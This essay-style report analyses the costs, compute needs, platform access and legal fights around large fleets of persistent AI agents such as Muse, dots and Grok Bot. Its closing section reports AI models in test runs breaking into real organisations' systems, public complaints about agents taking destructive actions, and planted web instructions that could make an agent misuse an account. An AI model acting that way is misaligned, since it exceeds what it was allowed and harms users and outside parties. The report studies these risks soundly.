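Because the harness resends the history on every round, the booking uses a total of 315,000 input tokens, and the office job uses 7.6 million. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 for a million tokens of input, a tenth of that if the input is cached, and $20 for a million tokens of output. If the agent writes 200 tokens per round, the booking costs about $1.34 without caching and $0.31 with it, excluding any charge for writing to the cache. The office job costs about $31 without caching and $4 with it. An operator can save more by dropping old screenshots or avoiding the screen,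 as the *StateAct* harness did when it cut costs to about a ninth.

### How many workers is that?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's chips could supply for tasks that AI could already do. The estimate is in units of human-equivalent work, not the number of agents running.

Epoch first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day. It estimated from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used about 480,000 of them to serve models. These could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, allowing for time spent idle or waiting for data, which is enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. As a cross-check, Epoch multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for outside developers, which gives 20 trillion. Its combined estimate had a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

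Epoch then converted tokens into working days in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, which is about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens a model needs, which may be many more than a person needs for the same task. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. That is 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

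Combining the two methods, Epoch estimated a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The article's headline refers to tens of millions, which is consistent with the same estimate because the interval extends so far above the median that the average is much higher. If the number follows a lognormal distribution with that median and a spread to match the interval, the average is about 53 million.

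This explanation is a guess, but it would also account for another inconsistency in the article. An older method divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, which Epoch takes to be 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times as large. An estimate of about 50 million would fit the factor of 500.

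The two methods give such different results because, on these assumptions, a brain performs about 120 trillion operations for each token's worth of thought, while GPT-5 performs less than 1 trillion per token. The brain method is weaker for this purpose because it doesn't account for how much computation existing models need for a task.

Epoch AI's 2026 data allow a rough update. Kimi K2.6 scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch's index of general capability, so the conversion based on METR's tasks should roughly apply to it. With 128,000 input tokens per request, the 3.4 million chips could produce 43 trillion tokens a day, enough to run 5 to 54 million digital workers. With 25,000 input tokens per request, they could run 65 to 650 million. These chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch found that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year.

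Existing consumer fleets need only a small part of this computing power. In the earlier illustration, Muse's 10 million accounts had an average of 52,000 agents running at once. At about four agents per chip, they would occupy some 12,000 chips, plus more for the evening peak. Giving a dot to 100 million subscribers, each active 5% of the time, would take about 1.2 million chips, a third of all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. This may explain why OpenAI started with a smaller group.

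Forecasters had expected millions of copies well before these products existed. Around 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it at ten tokens a second, and that those used to train GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of GPT-5. Epoch's 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for about 22 million copies of GPT-5 at that speed. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how low the forecast was, because Epoch counted all the chips OpenAI used to serve models, while Davidson counted only those for a training run. Davidson also expected GPT-5 to be ten times larger than GPT-4, but it was probably smaller, so each copy needed less computing power.

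In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that by about 2027 a company could run millions of copies of a model on the chips that had trained it, each as capable as a leading expert and 10 to 100 times faster. Within a year, enough chips existed to run millions of copies. Predicting what each copy can do is harder, and the completion rates on *OSWorld 2.0* show that models still fail at many ordinary office jobs.

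### What a month of work costs

Wang and colleagues valued their H200 chips at $4.54 an hour each. With ten to twelve agents on every four chips, an agent costs $1.51 to $1.82 per hour of work. The table shows how much work various monthly prices would pay for if all the money went to chips.

| Monthly price | Hours of work | Active share |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 11–13 | 1.5–1.8% |
| $30 | 17–20 | 2.3–2.7% |
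| $100 | 55–66 | 7.5–9% |
| $200 | 110–132 | 15–18% |

At the same rate, the fleet of five million agents on 100,000 chips would cost about $330 million a month, or $66 per agent. A company that owns its chips and fits more agents on each one would pay less, but a frontier model would need more chips than this 27B model. Pricing the same runs by tokens gave a wider range, from about $0.33 to $2.42 an hour.

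Virtual machines add to this cost. There seems to be no public figure for what OpenAI, Meta or SpaceXAI spends on them, so these numbers are only illustrative. If a small machine costs two cents an hour, running it all month costs about $15, most of a $20 subscription. Running it 5% of the time costs 73 cents. Operators of cheap agents therefore have to pause the machines between jobs or put many on the same server. Letting one customer's agents share a computer, as Grok Bot does, also lowers the cost.

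Waiting then costs almost nothing for the model, or for the computer if the operator pauses it. But some jobs need expensive equipment besides the model. In one of Wang and colleagues' chip-code tasks, each agent tested its programs on its own H100 chip, so a team of 100 agents used 100 chips for testing in addition to the 40 that ran the model.

### Usage limits and cheaper models

Subscriptions can cost less than the table suggests because most customers leave part of their allowance unused. The company loses money when too many customers use all of it. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) cites an estimate that full use of a $200 ChatGPT Pro plan could be worth $14,000 at the prices OpenAI charges developers. Those prices include a profit margin, so OpenAI's loss would be smaller than the $13,800 difference.

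At the end of October, Grok Bot's customers began to hit their usage limits much sooner than before. One ran out four days early and asked Elon Musk for a reset. Musk replied on 1 November that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue." Weeks earlier, he had said that people were using Grok Bot more each week as it became more useful. TechSpot reports that another customer went from 56% of the allowance to 100% in an hour, and that a customer calculated the service had become three times as expensive. It is unclear whether the change in limits affected every plan or only the cheapest, at $30 a month.

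Musk has not published the costs or the revenue. If all 800,000 paying weekly users were on the $30 plan, they would bring in $24 million a month. At the hourly rates above, one hour of agent work a day costs $46 to $55 a month, so a customer on that plan could easily cost more than they pay, especially if they run several Bots.

OpenAI rationed dots from the start. On the day it announced them, it also added a $500 subscription and reduced what customers got for $200 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*). In *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, Albergotti (2026) interprets the change as a sign that OpenAI was short of computing power.

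A month later Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business, described dots as "on the compute heavy side" (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). Every task had been running on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest model at the time. On 3 November, OpenAI introduced a router that sends some tasks to smaller models such as GPT-6.1 Terra.

Later in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. According to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so customers can do more within their limits. When dots reached the $20 plan on 2 December, Forlini reported that, by OpenAI's measurements, Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on more challenging everyday tasks.

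Part of the saving comes from no longer using such a large model for everything. On LifeVal, OpenAI's test of everyday tasks, GPT-5.6 had already scored within a point of GPT-6 Astra at about half the estimated cost, according to *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*. The cheapest plan that includes dots now brings in a fifth as much per customer as before. If the cost of everything a dot does fell to a seventh, use per customer could rise by 40% before OpenAI spent more per dollar of revenue than it did before. That margin is smaller if the saving applies only to harder tasks.

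Meta does not appear to have published what Muse costs to run. If 52,000 agents are active on average, which is a guess, the model would cost about $57 to $69 million a month at the hourly cost per agent from Wang and colleagues. That is $6 or $7 per account, or $23 to $28 per daily user, which is more than the $20 plan brings in from each paying user.

### A hundred agents for $1.3 million

Running about 100 persistent agents reportedly cost over a million dollars a month, but this figure is probably misleading. Hunt and colleagues cite it to argue that keeping agents running while they wait is expensive. They took it from an article on the site Forkast and noted that no vendor had confirmed it.

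The figures closely match a bill that Peter Steinberger, the developer of the open-source agent OpenClaw, posted in the spring of 2026. The bill was $1,305,088.81 for 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests over 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. A team of three incurred it by running about 100 instances of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Steinberger works for OpenAI, which covered the cost.

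These agents spent little of the month waiting. According to The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month*, they reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security holes and wrote fixes, and some listened in on meetings and began work on features the team discussed. On average, each agent sent a request every 34 seconds, day and night, and each request involved about 79,000 tokens. The bill therefore reflects constant work with long contexts, which makes it poor evidence about the cost of persistence itself.

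Steinberger also paid extra for the speed of Codex's "Fast Mode". Without it, the same work would have cost about $300,000, or $3,000 per agent, which is still 150 times the price of a $20 subscription. At that rate, $20 would have kept one agent running for less than five hours, so a personal agent on a $20 plan is possible only because it does far less work.

Typical coding use is much cheaper. OpenAI estimates that it costs $100 to $200 per developer per month, with large differences between users, according to Tom's Hardware. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, enough to pay about 38 software engineers for an eight-hour day at $75 an hour. Such spending can make sense when speed or a better result is worth more than the labour the agents replace.

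### Comparing agents with wages

A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, while Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's cost for the same task at $1 to $10. This comparison leaves out the cost of failures and of checking the work.

Let h be the cost of having a person do a task, c the cost of the agent's attempt, v the cost of checking it and p the chance of success. If a person redoes every failed task, the expected cost is

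c + v + (1 − p)h,

so the agent saves money when c + v is less than ph. The table uses $75 for the person's hour and $5 for the agent's attempt, with the same person checking the result.

| Success rate | Cost with a 5-minute check | Cost with a 30-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $18.75 | $50.00 |
| 75% | $30.00 | $61.25 |
| 45% | $52.50 | $83.75 |

Halving the price of the model would save $2.50 per task in every row, while reducing the check from 30 minutes to five would save $31.25. An operator with skilled staff should therefore often pay for a more reliable model, or for a program that checks part of the work, before looking for cheaper tokens. At a success rate of 45%, about the highest completion rate on *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent is worth using only if its mistakes are quick to find. The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. If 2% of tasks contain an undetected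 mistake that costs $1,000 to fix, that adds $20 per task.

For a consumer, the equivalent of a wage is the value of their own time. In the earlier illustration, Muse saved its users a net five minutes a day by handling two errands, or about two and a half hours a month. A $20 monthly plan would then cost $8 per hour saved, which many people would pay.

### Will efficiency outrun demand?

Fry expected efficiency to improve fast enough to bring dots to a mass market, and November's cheaper models support that view. Prices for developers have also fallen. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while the smaller Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. Both models cost half as much as their predecessors or less, which OpenAI attributes to improvements in inference and caching. Luna is cheap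 enough for an agent to use it to read every incoming email and call a stronger model only when one needs attention.

Users may give cheaper, more capable agents more work, which could offset savings in computing power. OpenAI plans to have dots work in a "background mode", which would raise their active share. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed, both by Google and worldwide, had been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grew 3.4-fold. Efficiency would have to improve about 2.9-fold every year to close that gap. At those rates, growth in token use would cancel out a single sevenfold saving in about 1.8 years. However, the tenfold growth probably overstates the growth in demand for chips, because tokens from small models need less computing power.

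Coding agents alone could use most of the capacity. Some of Apple's engineers may reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens, which at Kimi K2.6's prices buys about 25 million output tokens along with the input they require. Meta's staff averaged around 1 million output tokens each per day. Epoch calculates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at one of these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The 3.4 million chips could supply 500 million tokens per second with long contexts.

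In May, Epoch expected a shortage of computing power to raise the price of large models and move everyday users to smaller ones. By November, OpenAI had added a $500 plan and moved some of the dots' tasks to smaller models, and SpaceXAI had tightened Grok Bot's limits. List prices for mid-range models had fallen, though, so the shortage led mostly to rationing. Forlini describes bipartisan opposition to data centres across the United States, which could delay permits and the opening of new centres. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly to computing and infrastructure, and still lists a shortage of computing power among its main business risks.

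Whether cheaper models reduce total spending or lead people to run more agents probably depends on the work. A household has a limited number of errands, such as booking tables and chasing refunds, so once an agent handles them all, a cheaper model lowers the bill. A coding or research team can nearly always use another hundred attempts, so it will tend to spend any savings on more agents. Both kinds of fleet compete for the same chips, so companies may have to keep rationing personal agents even as each errand gets cheaper.

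## What can platform companies add, and what can they block?

An operator can rent nearly everything an agent needs besides the model, including a computer, a password store and a way to pay. But renting these doesn't give it permission from the websites where people have their accounts. A single agent can often manage without that permission, but a fleet of millions from one company is much easier to recognise and block.

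### What a model lacks

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pushchair for about $220. The model can compare pushchairs and choose one, but it only outputs text. Other software has to open the shop's page, sign in as the customer, enter an address and pay. The shop and the card company then have to accept the order.

Companies that already own parts of this chain have a head start. A cloud company has the servers for the agent's virtual machine. A browser maker stores its users' passwords, and a phone maker decides what one app may do to another. Payment companies hold card details and have experience detecting fraud. Email providers and social networks know a lot about their users' plans and tastes, and can offer an agent to people who already open their apps every day.

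Meta has several of these advantages. People can message Muse in WhatsApp, and the agent can turn a recipe they saved on Instagram into a grocery list. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) puts the free allowance at up to 100 million tokens a week. If the allowance counts every token the model reads, it would cover about 300 of the restaurant bookings costed earlier each week, at 315,000 input tokens per booking. Osmonbekov notes that Meta's advertising brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter, so the company can sustain a loss on Muse for longer than a startup could.

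But Meta owns no phone operating system and no card network, and even with its existing users it advertised Muse heavily.

### One purchase through Muse

The pushchair order starts on the user's own virtual machine, where Muse opens the shop's site in a browser. Meta says the machine is contained so that no other person's agent can reach it.

When the shop requires a login, Muse can use the user's password from secure storage on the same machine without receiving the password itself. This applies even to a password that the user types into the browser. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said that the harness runs in an isolated cell and doesn't receive real credentials either. A deceptive web page therefore can't cause the model to reveal a password, but it might still cause the model to misuse the account after signing in.

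When Muse tries to act on the shop's site, the Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises the action and, if none does, asks the user, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios reports that the Sentinel can also block an action outright. Users can allow Muse to read from a service but not change anything there, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Muse can normally search for pushchairs without asking, but it needs approval to place the order. Meta avoids asking about every small step because people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

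After the user approves, Link, a wallet run by the payment company Stripe, generates a card number that works only once. The shop charges that number and never receives the real one, so a thief who copied the shop's records would gain little. Link also covers eligible purchases against loss and damage, and Muse keeps a record of its actions.

The design protects the user from the shop and from the model's mistakes better than it protects the user from Meta. David Singleton, another Meta vice president, told Wired that the company could technically look inside the machines, although its policies forbid it. Meta has promised a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, and planned to release it by the end of 2026. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* points out that until then, Meta's commitment to keep conversations away from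 its advertising systems is a policy it could revoke.

Little of this depends on Meta being a social network. The virtual machine is ordinary cloud technology, though isolated with unusual care, and Stripe handles the payments. Meta also plans to support 1Password, an independent password manager.

### Dots, Windows, Chrome and the iPhone

OpenAI has put together similar parts for dots. On 2 December, according to Ortiz, dots became able to sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password. The same day, Plus subscribers in the United States got Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. Dots will later have their own email addresses, so users can forward them threads that need attention. These addresses could presumably also receive the confirmation messages that many sites send before letting anyone continue.

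Wallet is OpenAI's second attempt at shopping. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) reports that the company had moved away from Instant Checkout, an earlier feature for buying directly from the chat. Instant Checkout evidently didn't work even though OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users.

Microsoft has aimed its agent products at employers. In May 2025 it announced Entra Agent ID, which gives each agent an identity in the company's directory, and in November it added Windows 365 for Agents, which rents cloud PCs for agents to operate. An administrator can restrict or remove such an agent much as they would an employee's account. This approach suits large fleets because an employer that runs the agents also controls many of the accounts they need.

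Google owns a browser, a phone operating system, a password manager and a payment service. Its agentic checkout can buy a product once the price falls to the customer's limit (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, Google began letting Gemini operate Chrome on the user's own computer. Running there suits a persistent agent less well than running on a cloud machine, but it matters in court that the agent runs on the user's computer.

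Apple's main power over outside agents is to keep them from operating iPhone apps, because an ordinary iPhone app can't read another app's screen or press its buttons. App makers can offer particular actions to Siri through Apple's App Intents system, but they choose which ones. Outside agents therefore work mostly through websites and largely can't use services that exist only as iPhone apps.

Amazon sells tools for agents and also runs its own. Its cloud division rents out browsers for agents, and eMarketer's *Amazon opens Agentic Shopping Assistant to outside retailers* describes how other shops can now build assistants on Amazon's technology. In Amazon's own store, the assistant Rufus had 300 million users in 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive, and they were about 60% more likely to complete a purchase, though people who consult a shopping assistant may already be readier to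 buy. Rufus can buy an item automatically when it reaches a set price. For some products that Amazon doesn't stock, a "buy for me" button has Amazon place the order on another merchant's site, as Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* explains. Some of those merchants have objected, according to PaymentsJournal's *Retailers Fight Back Against Amazon's AI Shopping Program*. Amazon also objects when other companies' agents visit its own store.

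### How a website recognises an agent

A website can first check how a visitor identifies itself. Every browser sends a short description called the user-agent string, where an honest operator can name its agent. Sites can also publish a robots.txt file asking certain automated visitors to stay away. Amazon has listed two of OpenAI's bots in its file, but eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the request isn't legally binding and that a bot can ignore it.

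If a visitor doesn't identify itself, the site looks for other signs of automation. The network address may belong to a data centre, from which few human shoppers connect. Details such as the browser's fonts and graphics may match those of thousands of other visitors too exactly. The site can also watch the speed and order of requests, or set a puzzle meant to be easy only for people.

These methods were developed to stop scrapers, which copy pages in bulk, and bots that test stolen passwords or buy up tickets. A personal agent shares many of the outward signs of these bots, but it has a real customer's account and a working card, and it intends to buy a single item, such as a pushchair. Tech Monitor argues that retailers therefore have to judge what a visitor came to do, as well as whether it is a bot. A visitor's purpose is harder to detect than whether its traffic comes from a data centre,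 especially in the first minute of a visit, when a shopper's agent and a competitor's price scraper may both be reading product pages.

Blocking agents by their behaviour also turns away human customers by mistake. Suppose agents make 1% of a shop's million daily visits, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of people. It flags 9,500 agents and 9,900 people, so more than half of those turned away are human. If agents made 10% of the visits, the same detector would flag 95,000 agents and 9,000 people, and fewer than one in eleven of those turned away would be human. As fleets grow and make up a larger share of visits, a shop loses fewer human customers for each agent it blocks.

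A fleet run by one company is easier to spot than these figures suggest, because its agents share a harness, a browser build and a block of network addresses. A site that can recognise one agent can therefore recognise nearly all of them. The operator can try to disguise them, but it loses trust by doing so. According to Kairal's guide for online shops, when sites blocked the declared crawlers of the AI search company Perplexity, the network company Cloudflare found Perplexity disguising its traffic as an ordinary Chrome browser and changing addresses, at 3 to 6 million requests a day.

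Some sites block agents just to save money. The podcast Retail Media Breakfast Club explains that an agent with a browser loads every script and image on a page and often leaves without buying. The podcast quotes an analysis in which 71% of the sites that Cloudflare protects block GPTBot, though its host doubts the exact percentage. GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, so the figure is weak evidence of how many sites would block a customer's agent. During the shopping week around Black Friday in 2025, Akamai, which carries and filters web traffic, saw activity from training crawlers stay roughly level while activity from agents surged.

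### Refusals

Booking and shopping sites have mostly responded by changing their rules. Resy's threat to delete customers' accounts can deter people from using agents even if its detector misses most of them, since few diners would risk an account to save five minutes. eBay has banned agents that buy on a customer's behalf since February 2026, according to Kairal. Walmart told agents not to open checkout pages or place orders, eMarketer reports, but they can still browse.

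Amazon's decision to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, was the largest test so far. By Amazon's account, Meta never said that Muse would access its store. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, 12 days after the launch, Muse's users began to see a pop-up that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use." Bishop (2026) broke the news that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

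Amazon publicly argues for openness. A spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, saying they should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, lists Amazon's other complaints: Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and scrapes account data. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages and so recommend products without regard to the customer's history.

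The complaint about credentials doesn't contradict Meta's claim that Muse can't see passwords, because Meta can store a password on its servers without the model being able to read it. Amazon has reason to care about that storage, as Meta's customers do about whether Muse can read their passwords.

Amazon also has a financial reason to block shopping agents. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). It could lose some of that income if agents go straight to the best pushchair and skip the sponsored ones. The article also reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. The security complaints may still be valid, but this motive suggests that better security alone wouldn't persuade Amazon to let Muse back in.

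### Amazon against Perplexity

The main court case concerns Perplexity's browser, Comet, which has an optional agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

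Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts. She relied on Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures, a company that caused messages to appear on Facebook after being told to stop. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the matter.

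On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. When the customer asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for where to go next. Only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the judges treated the Assistant as a tool, so the person gaining access was the customer. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not count as accessing Amazon's servers.

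The judges added that the opposite reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an AI browser. They also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The decision is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the court wrote, and a footnote confirms that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes potential protection for developers, while Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns them not to treat the decision as a safe harbour. The latter cites the precedent of hiQ, which won a ruling that scraping LinkedIn's public pages was not hacking, then lost on LinkedIn's user agreement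 and ended up owing $500,000 in damages and subject to a permanent ban.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If that claim was about which computers contact Amazon, Amazon is disputing the fact that decided the appeal.

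The ruling helps Muse, dots and Grok Bot much less than it helps Comet. Their browsers run on virtual machines in a data centre, so the operator's hardware contacts the shop. Ropes & Gray think this design might lead to a different result. A persistent agent may also start work unprompted, whereas the judges stressed that the Assistant depended on the user's direction. The features that let an agent work all night therefore also take it outside the facts of this case. Meta could answer that each machine serves one customer, who chose to connect the account and approved the purchase. No court seems to have decided the point yet.

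The ruling also doesn't oblige any site to let an agent in. It removes one legal weapon, and Amazon can keep showing the pop-up.

### Signatures, mandates and Poppy

Several proposed standards would let agents access websites openly. The simplest, Web Bot Auth, establishes who operates an agent. The operator keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. The agent's browser signs its requests with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Anyone can copy Muse's user-agent string, but only someone with Meta's private key can produce a valid signature.

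According to Kairal, Cloudflare verifies agents by the signatures on their traffic, and Visa and Mastercard are building their agent payment programmes on the same method. It also reports that most agent traffic is still unsigned. Operators have little reason to sign if sites will then block their agents. A valid signature proves only which company runs the agent, so the site still has to trust that company's claim that a customer asked for the purchase.

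Payment standards are meant to supply that proof. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the customer has allowed the agent to buy. If the customer disputes the charge for the pushchair, the shop and the card company can compare the order with the mandate. In the same month, OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a shop offer its checkout to an agent and receive a payment token limited to that purchase.

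On 6 October 2026, Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", a newer proposal that covers the whole visit. *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Meta's part as an attempt to ease online shops' worries about Muse. According to the Personal Agent Protocol site, either a company currently blocks the agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do everything the customer can. The site adds that companies waste effort on detecting agents, and agents waste effort on avoiding detection.

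With Poppy, a company publishes a small file that lists what it offers agents and how they can sign in. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, but let it see reservations only after the guest has signed in and book only with the guest's approval. The guest signs in on the hotel's own page and chooses whether the agent may only read or also make changes. The agent then gets a token for this permission, so it never needs the guest's password. Either the guest or the hotel can revoke the token. In one session, the agent can use the hotel's direct software connections, browse its pages or talk to its customer-service agent. In a conversation, each side has to state whether a person or an AI is speaking.

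Poppy so far offers only a choice between read and write permission. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, lists finer limits among later features. Muse's owners can already restrict a permission to one transaction, but only on Meta's side, where the hotel can't check the restriction. Poppy also leaves payments to a later extension.

Neely (2026) argues in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that an open standard can still let someone charge for access. Most customers will accept the default permissions, so whoever sets them effectively sets the rules, and whoever is in the session when the customer pays can take a fee. Meta has said that it will charge businesses when Muse helps complete a sale. A shop that adopts the standard may avoid screen-clicking agents but still end up with a new middleman.

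Adoption is at an early stage. Ten organisations backed Poppy at its launch, including Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and the startup Instinct, and draft 0.1 of the specification came out on 9 October. There seems to be no count of the companies that use it. eMarketer also lists Shopify and Walmart among companies that restrict outside agents, which suggests they object mainly to the terms on which agents access their sites. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that adoption would probably be uneven, but that the market would move away from agents navigating every site like a human.

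eMarketer expects AI platforms to account for $20.9 billion of retail e-commerce sales in 2026, nearly four times the 2025 figure but only 1.5% of the total.

### When the card limit comes first

A fleet can run into limits unrelated to the model, as Muse did in its first week. Zuckerberg said Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits because purchases exceeded what anyone had expected. Shopping was the most common use of the agent, and the average purchase was more than $200.

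He didn't say which limits these were or how far they rose, and Stripe declined to comment. A plausible explanation is that a payment company can lose money between the moment a shop gets paid and the moment the customer's payment is secure. At 100,000 purchases a day of $200 each, a two-day gap would leave $40 million outstanding. These numbers are illustrative, and $20 million a day may be too high, since eMarketer forecasts about $57 million a day for all AI platforms together. But the potential loss grows in proportion to the fleet, and a sudden rise in automated purchases by new customers looks much like fraud.

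Nearly every outside service a fleet uses has a limit of this kind. Email providers cap how many messages an account can send, app connections cap requests per minute, and shops cap orders per customer. Companies set these caps with human customers in mind. An operator with a few hundred agents may never notice them, but one with millions has to negotiate them in advance. Meta was better placed to get a quick answer from Stripe than an unknown startup would have been.

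### Does a fleet need permission?

Some people expect platform ownership to determine who can run a large fleet. Others think an agent that reads the screen and clicks needs nobody's permission, because it can use any site its owner can.

The second view is roughly right about one agent on one laptop. Such an agent uses the customer's own browser and home network address, the Ninth Circuit has treated the customer as the one who enters the site, and a shop that tries to detect the agent will also flag human customers. The view is much less accurate for a persistent fleet. Muse could operate Amazon's store well through the screen, but Amazon still blocked it within two weeks. Meta could perhaps have disguised its agents, but it wants shops to join Poppy and pay it fees, and few would do so if Meta hid its agents from them.

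The case for platform ownership does not distinguish between owning the tools an agent uses and owning the destinations it needs to reach. Owning the tools (the cloud, the password manager, the wallet) seems to matter less than one might expect, because they are for sale. OpenAI accepts 1Password, Meta pays through Stripe, and Instinct offers a similar agent without owning any large platform. Owning a destination matters more. Amazon can keep agents out of its store and Apple can keep them out of iPhone apps, and having billions of users did not give Meta a way around either restriction.

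But each of these owners controls only its own part of the internet. A month after Amazon's block, Zuckerberg reported that people had set up more than 10 million Muse agents and were still using them mainly to shop. Smaller shops have less advertising revenue to protect than Amazon and more to gain from a $200 order. An operator can therefore build a very large fleet without Amazon's consent if its customers are willing to shop elsewhere. It would have much more trouble if card companies or the main email providers refused to deal with its agents, since nearly every errand passes through one of them.

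## What goes wrong when one agent runs in millions of copies?

An error that each owner would see about once in a century can happen dozens of times a day in a large fleet. Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same situations, so many can fail at once. Operators can limit the damage, but they can't yet reliably stop planted instructions, and people can check only a tiny part of what a fleet does.

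### Fifty errors a day

Suppose 2.5 million agents are active in a day, roughly Muse's daily use in October. Each takes 20 consequential actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file, and one action in a million goes seriously wrong. The last two numbers are guesses for illustration. The fleet then makes

2,500,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000,000 = 50 serious errors a day,

or about 18,000 a year. A single agent makes one every 137 years.

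Owners therefore learn almost nothing about such errors from experience. If the true rate were ten times higher, the fleet would make 500 serious errors a day, but about half the owners would still see none in ten years. Testing is also slow, because a developer would need about three million test actions without a serious error to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million, and the tests would have to resemble what customers do.

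Rare failures are easy to miss unless many runs are checked. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found that in six of them its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to TechSpot. That is about one run in 23,500, so a random check of a thousand runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding one.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Neither this figure nor the one from the smaller set estimates the rate for customers, because the smaller set consists of hacking exercises and the models in most of the larger set showed no sign of having internet access.

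Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents in ordinary use from public posts. A language model sorted the complaints, rating 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and classifying 622 as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many jobs ran without incident.

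### Why copies fail together

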